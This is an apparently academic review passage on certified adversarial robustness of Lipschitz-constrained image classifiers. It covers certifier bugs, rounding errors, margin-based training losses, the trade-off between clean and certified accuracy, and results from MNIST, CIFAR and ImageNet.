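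Tobler and colleagues found a much worse failure in a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published in 2021. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no defence against attacks, to 98.45% accuracy. Then they repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the logits, and therefore the network's robustness, essentially unchanged. But the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Attacks within that budget changed the network's label for 8,682 of the certified test digits. For comparison, the highest certified accuracy at this budget in Huang and colleagues' MNIST experiments was 55.8%, for a network trained specifically for certification.

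The cause was a programming error in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling a vector, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length. This makes no difference for a vector of ordinary length, but with very small weights the added number is larger than the length, so each rescaling leaves the vector too short. The program therefore underestimated the constant of the shrunken layer but calculated the constant of the enlarged last layer correctly. As a result, the product of the layers' constants was far too small.

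Tobler and colleagues found two more flaws in the same program. It certified any output whose logits were all equal, at every budget, although the corresponding input lies exactly on a decision boundary. When the weights were extremely small, it could also round the Lipschitz constant down to zero and then certify everything.

All three flaws require unusual weights or inputs, which an attacker could supply, for instance by publishing a manipulated network. On three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally, the faulty program's certified accuracy was at most 0.22 points above that of their own verified certifier. The 98.42% is evidence about the program but only weak evidence about typical published results.

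### Bounds that err on the safe side

Tsuzuku and colleagues had already proposed adding a correction to the result of power iteration. With one random start, their proof guarantees an upper bound with only about 20% probability. Taking the largest corrected value from 128 starts reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion.

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing M with MᵀM squares the spectral norm, so after n replacements the method computes the Frobenius norm and takes the square root n times. For the matrix in the example, the estimates are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001. Because stopping early can only overestimate the spectral norm, the certified radius is smaller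 than it could be but still valid.

They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. Murray later ran the large matrix products in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven limit on the rounding error, which cut the time for CIFAR-10 to 19.5 seconds.

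Networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz also need checking. Brau and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that one early method only penalises weight matrices for departing from the required form. Training brings the matrices close to that form but doesn't guarantee that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

### Rounding in the network itself

Even an exact certifier's proof applies to a network that calculates with real numbers, but actual networks round after every operation, so a certificate can be false. Murray found false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier for all three of its networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray's search found none for ordinary test images at the usual budgets.

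An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers make the rounding errors about a million times bigger. The network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 predictions at a budget of 0.3. For 24 of the certified predictions, Murray found an image within the budget that received a different label. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

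A larger L can't solve this, because rounding can shift the logits by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray's solution is to require a larger lead over every rival class:

lead > L · ε + E₀ + E_ε.

L is the Lipschitz constant for that pair of classes. E₀ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at the original image, and E_ε bounds it at any image within the budget. The new check rejected every false certificate the searches had found. On MNIST it reduced the share of certified predictions only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, because the worst-case allowance for rounding was on average slightly larger than L · ε. Murray recovered part of the loss, raising the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%, by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and using the measurements to tighten the allowance.

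## How is a network trained to have a larger gap?

The certified radius is gap / (√2 · L), so training can enlarge it by widening the gap while holding L fixed, or by lowering L. Ordinary training also widens the gap, but it doesn't constrain L, which can grow just as fast.

### Why cross-entropy alone isn't enough

For a true class y, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(−(F_y − Fᵢ))), where the sum covers every other class i.

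The cross-entropy loss falls as the true class's score rises relative to any other class's score, and it approaches zero only if the signed gap grows without limit. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore describe cross-entropy as a smooth substitute for maximising the gap.

The network can widen the gap by multiplying all its logits by the same factor, which doesn't move the decision boundary. The certified radius doesn't change either, because L grows by that factor too. For the logits 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0, with the first class as the true one, the loss is 0.235. Multiplying the logits by ten cuts it to below 0.000001. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every image that the network already classifies correctly, so gradient descent can always make progress this way.

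The gap at an image can also grow without rescaling, even while the boundary stays close, if the logits change rapidly near the boundary. Fazlyab and colleagues certified no images for their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

A 1-Lipschitz network can't use either route, since its gap is never more than √2 times the input margin. Training can therefore widen the gap only by moving the decision boundary farther from the input or by making the logits change at a rate closer to the maximum. The second option tightens the certificate but doesn't change the input margin.

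### Controlling the rate of change

Most 1-Lipschitz networks are designed to have orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. This matters because shrinkage compounds. If each of ten layers shortened every vector by a fifth, the logits could change at only 11% of the permitted rate, and the gaps would be small. Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose orthogonality. Some add a penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix, but this only brings W close to orthogonal. Others train unrestricted parameters and convert them with a fixed formula. BRONet's layers, for example, use W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is orthogonal for any V with independent columns. Others change the optimiser so that every training step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another. Between the linear layers, many of these networks use MaxMin, which sorts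 values in pairs and so preserves length, unlike ReLU.

The alternative is to leave the layers unrestricted and add a bound on L to the loss. The simplest version minimises −gap + λ · L, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fazlyab and colleagues consider this too indirect, because one constant for the whole network gives a crude bound on the lead of one class over another, so they compute a separate constant for each pair of classes.

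They also replace the product of the layers' norms with a tighter bound. ReLU(v) equals v/2 + |v|/2, and the first part is linear, so it allows neighbouring weight matrices to be multiplied together before taking the norm. For two layers W₀ and W₁, the bound becomes

½ · ‖W₁W₀‖ + ½ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖.

In the earlier example of two layers that triple different parts of a vector, this gives ½ · 3 + ½ · 9 = 6 instead of 9. The difference can be much larger in practice. For the paper's MNIST network, √2 · L from the product of norms was about 2,760, while the tighter bounds for individual pairs averaged 64. A loose bound also harms training, because the loss then penalises the network for a sensitivity it doesn't have.

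### Losses that stop at a target

The hinge loss rewards a larger gap only until the image has a certificate for the chosen budget ε. With g for the signed gap, it is

ℓ = max(0, √2 · L · ε − g).

In a 1-Lipschitz network with ε = 108/255, the target is a gap of about 0.60. The loss falls by as much as the gap grows until the gap reaches the target. The loss is then zero, and the image no longer affects the weights.

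Certified radius maximisation, Fazlyab and colleagues' method, has a similar cut-off but applies it to the radius. For each correctly classified image, they calculate

R = the smallest value, over all i ≠ y, of (F_y − Fᵢ) / L_yi,

where L_yi bounds how fast the lead over class i can change. If R is at most a cap r₀, the loss is

ℓ = cross-entropy − λ · R_soft, with R_soft = −(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t · (F_y − Fᵢ) / L_yi).

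R_soft is a smooth lower estimate of R. It depends on every rival, with the most weight on the closest, and it approaches R as t grows. If R exceeds r₀ or the prediction is wrong, the loss is just the cross-entropy. The caps in the earlier MNIST table are values of r₀.

Scaling up the logits doesn't change R, but it lowers the cross-entropy, even for images whose R is already above the cap r₀. The gap and L can therefore keep growing together after the reward for a larger R has stopped.

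The reward also has to be strong enough relative to the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, Fazlyab and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 64.2% at 36/255 with λ = 15, but 0% with λ = 5. They also had to use cross-entropy alone for the first ten passes through the training images, because otherwise the network learned poorly or not at all.

### Losses that fade beyond the target

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training raises the score of every wrong class before computing the usual cross-entropy loss. For a desired radius c, each training step runs as follows.

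1. Compute the logits for a batch of images.
2. Estimate the bound on L from the current weights, with one step of power iteration per layer that continues from the previous batch's result.
3. Add √2 · c · L to every logit except the true class's.
4. Apply softmax and cross-entropy to the altered logits.
5. Update the weights, using the gradient through both the logits and L.

After step 3, the true class still has the largest logit only if g is greater than √2 · c · L, meaning the certified radius is greater than c. Gradient descent can improve the result by widening the gap or lowering L.

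The head start also changes the effect of rescaling. Suppose a network with two classes has g = 1.4 and L = 1. With c = 0.5, the altered gap is 1.4 − 0.71 = 0.69, and doubling all the logits lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.22. With c = 1.5, the altered gap is −0.72, and halving the logits lowers the loss from 1.12 to 0.89. Larger logits therefore help only images that already have the desired radius. If c is so large that no image can reach it, shrinking the logits to zero minimizes the loss, and Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions are optimal in this case.

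In a 1-Lipschitz network, one can use L = 1 throughout, so the head start becomes a fixed offset ξ. Brau and colleagues describe a version by Prach and Lampert that also divides the logits by a temperature T:

ℓ = −T · log p_y, with p = softmax((F − ξ · e_y) / T).

Here e_y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so the formula subtracts ξ from the true class's logit only. With two classes, this simplifies to

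ℓ = T · log(1 + exp((ξ − g) / T)).

When the gap equals ξ, widening it by a small amount lowers the loss by half that amount, whatever the temperature T. As T approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss with target ξ. A higher temperature makes the transition more gradual, so the loss still falls appreciably as the gap widens beyond the target. When the gap is already one unit above the target, a small increase lowers the loss by 0.02 times that increase at T = 0.25 and by 0.27 times at T = 1. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

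GloRo, the training method to which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's flawed certifier belongs, turns certification into classification. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, describe how it adds an artificial class ⊥, meaning "abstain", with the logit

F_⊥ = the largest value, over all i ≠ a, of Fᵢ + ε · K_ai.

Here a is the predicted class and K_ai bounds how fast its lead over class i can change. If ⊥ has the largest logit, the network abstains. Otherwise its prediction has a certificate for ε. For example, if the logits are 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0 and each K is √2, then F_⊥ is 4.31 at ε = 0.5, which is below 5.0, so the network answers. At ε = 1.5, F_⊥ rises to 5.72 and the network abstains. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes including ⊥, which rewards answers that are both correct and certified. As with other uses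 of cross-entropy, the incentive to widen the gap shrinks beyond the target but never reaches zero.

F_⊥ depends only on the rival class closest to overtaking the predicted class. Training with it therefore widens the gap to one rival at a time, which can let another become the closest. Hu and colleagues found that on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images during the first 100 passes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figure was about 10%.

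Hu and colleagues' refinement, EMMA, acts on all rivals at once:

ℓ = −log(exp(F_y) / Σ exp(Fᵢ + εᵢ · K_yi)).

The sum now includes the true class, for which nothing is added. For each rival class, εᵢ is the radius certified against that class, (F_y − Fᵢ) / K_yi, clipped to between 0 and ε. If the rival's score is higher than the true class's, nothing is added to it. If the rival's score could reach the true class's within ε, just enough is added to make them equal. Otherwise, the full ε · K_yi is added.

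With the same three logits, ε = 1.5 and the first class as the true one, EMMA raises the second logit from 3.6 to 5.0 and the third from 1.0 to 3.12. GloRo's abstain class would be at 5.72, well ahead of the true class, so EMMA sets a less strict requirement for an image that is far from its target. Because εᵢ is held constant when the gradient is calculated, raising F_y, lowering Fᵢ or lowering K_yi reduces the loss even when the two logits are tied. Using EMMA and a new network design, Hu and colleagues certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at 36/255, the first deterministic certificates at that scale.

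The logit annealing loss, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, fades much faster. It uses the same probabilities p as the loss with an offset and a temperature, and multiplies that loss by another factor:

ℓ = −T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y.

Lai and colleagues generally use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The extra factor is close to 1 when p_y is small and close to 0 when p_y is near 1. They reason that a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity and shouldn't use it on images whose gaps are already large.

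### A loss that keeps rewarding the gap

Certificate regularization, which Singla, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2022, subtracts a multiple of the gap from the cross-entropy:

ℓ = cross-entropy − γ · max(g, 0).

This term has no target gap. For a correct prediction, it adds the same reward γ for each additional unit of gap, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. It adds nothing for a wrong prediction. With two classes and γ = 0.5, the loss's total reward per unit of gap therefore doubles from 0.5 for an image that is barely misclassified to 1.0 for one that is barely classified correctly.

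Lai and colleagues criticise this jump. They also object that the term's gradient grows without limit as p_y approaches 1, so that images near that limit outweigh the others. The second objection is misleading because they measure the gradient with respect to p_y. Near p_y = 1, a tiny rise in probability requires a large increase in the gap, so a constant reward per unit of gap becomes a very large reward per unit of probability. The network's weights affect the loss through the logits, and the term's gradient with respect to the gap is always −γ. The term does dominate the loss on images with large gaps, but only because the cross-entropy's gradient shrinks.

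### Which images receive the push

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes correctly classifies two images, one with a gap of 0.2 and one with a gap of 2.0. Their certified radii are about 0.14 and 1.41. In the table, "push" is how much the loss falls per unit of extra gap. The hinge loss uses ε = 108/255, and certificate regularization uses γ = 0.5. The other two losses use T = 0.75 and ξ = 2, and logit annealing also uses β = 5.

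| Loss | Value at gap 0.2 | Value at gap 2.0 | Push at gap 0.2 | Push at gap 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Logit annealing | 1.21 | 0.02 | 1.26 | 0.07 |
| Offset and temperature | 1.87 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Certificate regularization | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

The image with the small gap receives all of the push under the hinge loss, about 95% under logit annealing, and only 61% under certificate regularization. In certificate regularization, the cross-entropy term contributes only 0.12 to the push on the image with the large gap, but the gap term still contributes 0.50. Logit annealing's extra factor, (1 − p_y)⁵, reduces the push on that image from 0.50, the value with only an offset and a temperature, to 0.07.

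Lai and colleagues compared the certified radii that three losses produced on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| With certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

Certificate regularization spread the radii out, with a longer tail of very large ones. Logit annealing gave a higher median radius and less spread. This matches the calculation. But logit annealing also changes the offset and temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fading.

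A test that varied only β comes closer. Raising β from 1 to 7, which makes the reward fade faster, lowered CIFAR-100 certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1% but barely changed it at 36/255, from 35.5% to 35.7%. Faster fading produced fewer large certificates, as expected, but hardly any more small ones.

The benefit of a special loss also varies between networks. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised a small 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%. Adding logit annealing to the much larger BRONet-L lowered its certified accuracy from 43.0% to 42.5%. Extra training data helped far more than either change of loss. A BRONet of the same size trained with four million additional computer-generated images reached 54.5%.

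## Why can maximising the gap lower clean accuracy?

If a loss rewards large gaps strongly enough, the classifier that minimises it may misclassify some images. The clearest case is a loss that consists only of the signed gap. Béthune and colleagues worked out what this loss produces with two classes and a 1-Lipschitz function f that gives each image a single score, positive for class + and negative for class −. The signed gap is then f(x) for an image of class + and −f(x) for an image of class −. Misclassified images count as negative in the average, because confidence in a wrong answer is harmful.

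### The largest average gap

Maximising the mean signed gap is also how the critic is trained in a Wasserstein GAN, a method of training image generators. The critic is a second network that learns to score real images as far above generated ones as a 1-Lipschitz function can. For two equally common classes, the largest mean signed gap is half the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the mass moved times the distance it moves.

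The objective has no separate penalty for errors, so very large gaps on some inputs can outweigh wrong predictions on others. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the two classes are equally likely. Class + has 60% of its points at 0 and 40% at 2. Class − has 40% of its points at 1 and 60% at 3.

A zigzag function with the values 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 at the four positions has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere. It classifies every point correctly with a signed gap of 0.5. The straight line f(x) = 0.5 − x has the values 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. It misclassifies the points at 2, which make up 20% of the data, but its mean signed gap is

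0.3 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.2 · (−1.5) + 0.3 · 2.5 = 0.7.

The two functions differ after 1. The zigzag rises between 1 and 2, so it classifies the points at 2 correctly. The straight line keeps falling, so its values at 2 and 3 are 2 lower than the zigzag's. This lowers the mean by 0.4 through the 20% of points at 2 and raises it by 0.6 through the 30% at 3, a net gain of 0.2. No 1-Lipschitz function has a higher mean than 0.7, because the Wasserstein-1 distance between these classes is 1.4.

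Adding a constant to f doesn't change the mean gap, because it raises the gaps of one class by as much as it lowers those of the other. The line 1.5 − x therefore does equally well on the objective, even though it misclassifies the points at 1 and 2.

| Function | Mean signed gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at budget 0.4 | Robust accuracy at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
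| 0.5 − x | 0.7 | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 1.5 − x | 0.7 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At a budget of 0.4, the zigzag is better in every respect except the average gap. At a budget of 1, it is not robust at any point, because neighbouring points of different classes are only 1 apart, which gives each an input margin of 0.5. The best possible robust accuracy at that budget is 60%, and any classifier that reaches it must misclassify the points at 1 and 2, so no network or training method can avoid the trade-off here.

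Béthune and colleagues proved that the error of the gap-maximising function can come arbitrarily close to one half even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose the example is extended to 100 points per class that alternate along the line, with slightly more of class + at the left end and slightly more of class − at the right. The function with the largest mean gap is again a straight line, so it has only one threshold, and the best threshold classifies barely more than 50.5% of the data correctly. A zigzag function would classify every point correctly.

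### How temperature and offset move a classifier

Practical losses also penalise errors, but they can come close to this extreme. For example, the loss with offset ξ and temperature T is nearly a constant minus half the signed gap when T is much larger than the gaps, so minimising it is nearly the same as maximising the mean signed gap. When T is close to zero and there is no offset, only misclassified inputs contribute to the loss.

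For the four-point example, one can calculate exactly which 1-Lipschitz function minimises the loss with ξ = 0.

| Temperature | Signed gap at 0 and 3 | Signed gap at 1 and 2 | Mean signed gap | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.22 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 2.7 or more | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.70 | 60% |

The outer points make up 60% of the data, and their gaps can grow only if the gaps of the inner points shrink. A higher temperature T maintains the reward for widening gaps that are already large, so the outer gaps grow and the inner gaps shrink. Clean accuracy stays at 100% until T reaches about 1.44, when the inner gaps reach zero, and then drops to 60%.

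Raising the offset ξ has a similar effect. When T is near zero, ξ acts as a target for the gap, and the zigzag meets any target up to 0.5 at every point. When the target is above 1, the minimiser misclassifies the points at 1 and 2, because bringing the outer points' gaps closer to the target lowers the loss by more than misclassifying the inner points raises it.

Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the size of the gaps. The 1-Lipschitz network that Brau and colleagues plotted had a gap of 0.34 on a CIFAR-10 image. With no offset and the usual T = 1, the loss pushes on such an image with a strength of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for an image on the decision boundary, so it hardly distinguishes images that need a larger gap from images that don't. With T = 0.25, the push on the first image falls to 0.20. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers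 reported for 1-Lipschitz networks to the default temperature.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with small 1-Lipschitz networks of 0.4 million parameters. They varied the temperature of the cross-entropy, the target of the hinge loss, and the settings of a third loss that mixes the hinge loss with the mean signed gap. For a given architecture, the results lay along a curve on which higher clean accuracy came with lower robust accuracy, and changing a loss's settings moved the network along it. With well-chosen settings, a small network reached 88.2% clean accuracy. (Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by their temperature instead of dividing by it, so a high value in their paper corresponds to a low T here.)

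Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, found the same pattern in object detection, where a network must draw boxes around objects as well as name them. They built a version of a standard detector with Lipschitz-constrained layers and trained it at several values of the temperature T on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Raising T lowered the detector's score on clean images and raised its score under an attack that makes objects vanish from the output. The trade-off also appeared under an attack on the positions of the boxes, even though T affected only the part of the loss for naming objects. The detector has no certificates, so these results are evidence only about resistance to attacks.

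The constraint's effect on performance varied greatly between tasks. *LipSSD* measures performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On clean Pascal VOC images, the ordinary detector scored 78.7, a loosely constrained version 65.1 and a tightly constrained one 56.6. On KITTI, a set of street scenes with three kinds of object, the scores in the same order were 79.8, 80.0 and 76.8. On LARD, where the task is to find runways, they were 95.1, 95.4 and 94.8. Part of the drop on Pascal VOC may have come from training without pretrained weights, which Lébé and colleagues could not use with orthogonal layers.

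### Can every image have a large gap?

Lai and colleagues explain the trade-off by a lack of capacity. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a family can match random labels of +1 and −1 on a given set of inputs. Their theorem concerns a loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 once the gap exceeds a target, and in between for smaller gaps. With probability at least 1 − η, for n training images,

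average training loss ≥ error rate on new images − 2 · complexity − 3 · √(ln(1/η) / 2n).

A small Lipschitz constant L limits the complexity to L times the average image length ‖x‖, divided by the target gap. Lai and colleagues conclude that training can't enlarge the gap without limit for every image at once, so they made the reward in logit annealing fade.

The theorem is weaker support for this conclusion than it seems. It prevents the training loss from being far below the error rate on new images, but every training image could still have a large gap if that error rate were zero. The limit on complexity is also too loose to matter at ordinary budgets. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of √3072 × 0.5, or about 28. With L = 1 and a target gap of 0.6, images of that length give a limit of about 46, but the theorem is informative only when the complexity is below one half.

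The distance between images of different classes also limits the gap, whatever the network's capacity. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance D apart and a classifier gets both right. The predicted class must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so their input margins add up to at most D. In a 1-Lipschitz network, their gaps therefore add up to at most √2 · D. Whether this limit prevents useful gaps depends on how close images of different classes are.

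Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constraint does not by itself lower accuracy. Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant, if that constant is finite, makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its decisions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it reproduced 99.96% of those labels, which shows that such networks can have very complicated decision boundaries.

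Rescaling leaves open whether a classifier can be accurate and have large certificates too. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that it can if the classes are far enough apart. For two classes, let d₊(x) and d₋(x) be the distances from x to the nearest possible input of class + and of class −. The function

f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2

is 1-Lipschitz, because neither distance can change faster than x moves. At an input of class +, d₊ is zero and f is half the distance to the other class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, f classifies every input correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In the four-point example, this function is the zigzag.

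Yang and colleagues also measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets, and concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". These measurements can't rule out closer pairs among images outside the datasets, but such pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. The larger practical difficulty is that calculating f requires knowing every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a small sample.

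Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks can give all the training images large gaps. They set the offset to √2, the gap that certifies a radius of 1, and trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes without altering the images between passes. A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at an ℓ2 budget of 1, more than twice the largest budget usually reported. Two correctly classified images of different classes can both have a certified radius of 1 only if they are at least 2 apart. The conflict in the four-point example therefore hardly arises among these 50,000 images at ordinary budgets.

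On test images, the same networks did much worse at every budget. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity isn't the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10, though they expect larger networks to help if the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude.

Training accuracy can therefore help identify the cause of a drop in clean accuracy. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images at several temperatures T. With a high T, accuracy on training and validation images was similar, but both levelled off early. With a low T, the networks fitted the training images better but needed more data before validation accuracy caught up. A loss that puts too much weight on the gap thus causes errors on the training images too, whereas a shortage of data mainly causes errors on new images.

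### Why large gaps need more data

Prach and Lampert proved that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. Their construction works for any number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, and a fixed table assigns a label to each of the about 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is +δ or −δ, where δ is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.

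A classifier that reads the sign of the last coordinate is right every time, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to use the other 22 coordinates and look up the label in the table. No change smaller than 1 can flip any of their signs, so a classifier that had the whole table would be perfectly robust. But 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the table, and when the labels are random, those entries give no information about the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, no learning method can exceed about 50.6% robust accuracy.

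Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar division in CIFAR-10. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, accuracy was about 39%.

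A 1-Lipschitz network can't make much use of such features, because a faint feature can contribute only a small gap. Training with a loss that rewards a large gap therefore favours features with more variation, which may generalise less well. An ordinary network that used only the first 16 directions, which hold about 72% of the variance, correctly classified over 99% of the training images but only about 43% of the test images.

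In a final test, they kept the first 16 directions and the faint ones after the 512th, and removed everything in between. Ordinary training still reached 86% test accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. This is the best evidence for how requiring large gaps lowers clean accuracy on photographs. The faint features reliably predict the class, and the network loses accuracy when it can't use them.

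### The effects of loss, size and data

The choice of loss alone can greatly change a network's accuracy. Prach and Lampert designed an architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 with another. The low clean accuracy of many certified networks therefore isn't fixed by their layers, although no loss gave this architecture both results at once.

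More data improves both measures. When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the number of images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. They kept computation constant by making more passes through the smaller sets. Extra computation without extra images helped much less. The gains from more data shrink as certified accuracy approaches 100%, as their results on MNIST show.

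A training set can also be enlarged with generated images. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. With five million of these, a 1-Lipschitz network's clean accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.4%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 64.4% to 69.1%. Ten million generated images were no better than five million. The networks that gained most tended to be those with the largest difference between training and test accuracy, as one would expect if a shortage of data was limiting their accuracy.

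*LipNeXt* reports enough models to separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Its smallest CIFAR-10 network has 64 million parameters, a clean accuracy of 81.5%, and certified accuracies of 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The table shows how many percentage points each successive change added.

| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
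| From 64 to 256 million parameters, original images only | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Adding generated images | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| From 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated images | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

On the original images, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the largest budget. *LipNeXt* attributes this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images does not carry over to new ones. The generated images helped at every budget, most of all at the largest, where a classifier depends most on features with high variation. When training included these images, enlarging the network no longer lowered certified accuracy. Each comparison is between single models, so differences of less than a point mean little.

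The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255 with a clean accuracy of 92.7%, and beats AOL Large on both measures. For a fixed network and training set, changing the loss usually raises one measure and lowers the other, but better data and larger networks can raise both.

*LipNeXt*'s best results on harder datasets are much lower. The models for the two CIFAR datasets used generated images, and the other two didn't.

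| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Network size matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In tests on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. So we shouldn't extend Prach and Lampert's finding on CIFAR-10, that capacity isn't the bottleneck, to larger datasets.

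Training for a larger radius still makes clean accuracy much lower on ImageNet. The two-billion-parameter network in the table was trained for a budget of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same training images for a budget of 1, it certified 22.4% of images at that budget, but its clean accuracy was 41.0%, 16 points lower than that of the network in the table.

No one knows how much of the remaining loss in clean accuracy more data could recover. Brau and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the best of which used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. If the trend in those results holds, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations. Certified training may scale differently,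 but Brau and colleagues doubt that adding data can keep improving its results indefinitely either.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the trade-offs of robustness more broadly by comparing 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Its fairest comparison matches each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and attack budget | Robust networks | Mean difference in clean accuracy |
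|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 points |

About half of these matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the difference on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 differences grow slightly. The networks are also matched only by architecture, so a robust network may have had more training data than its ordinary counterpart, which would make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

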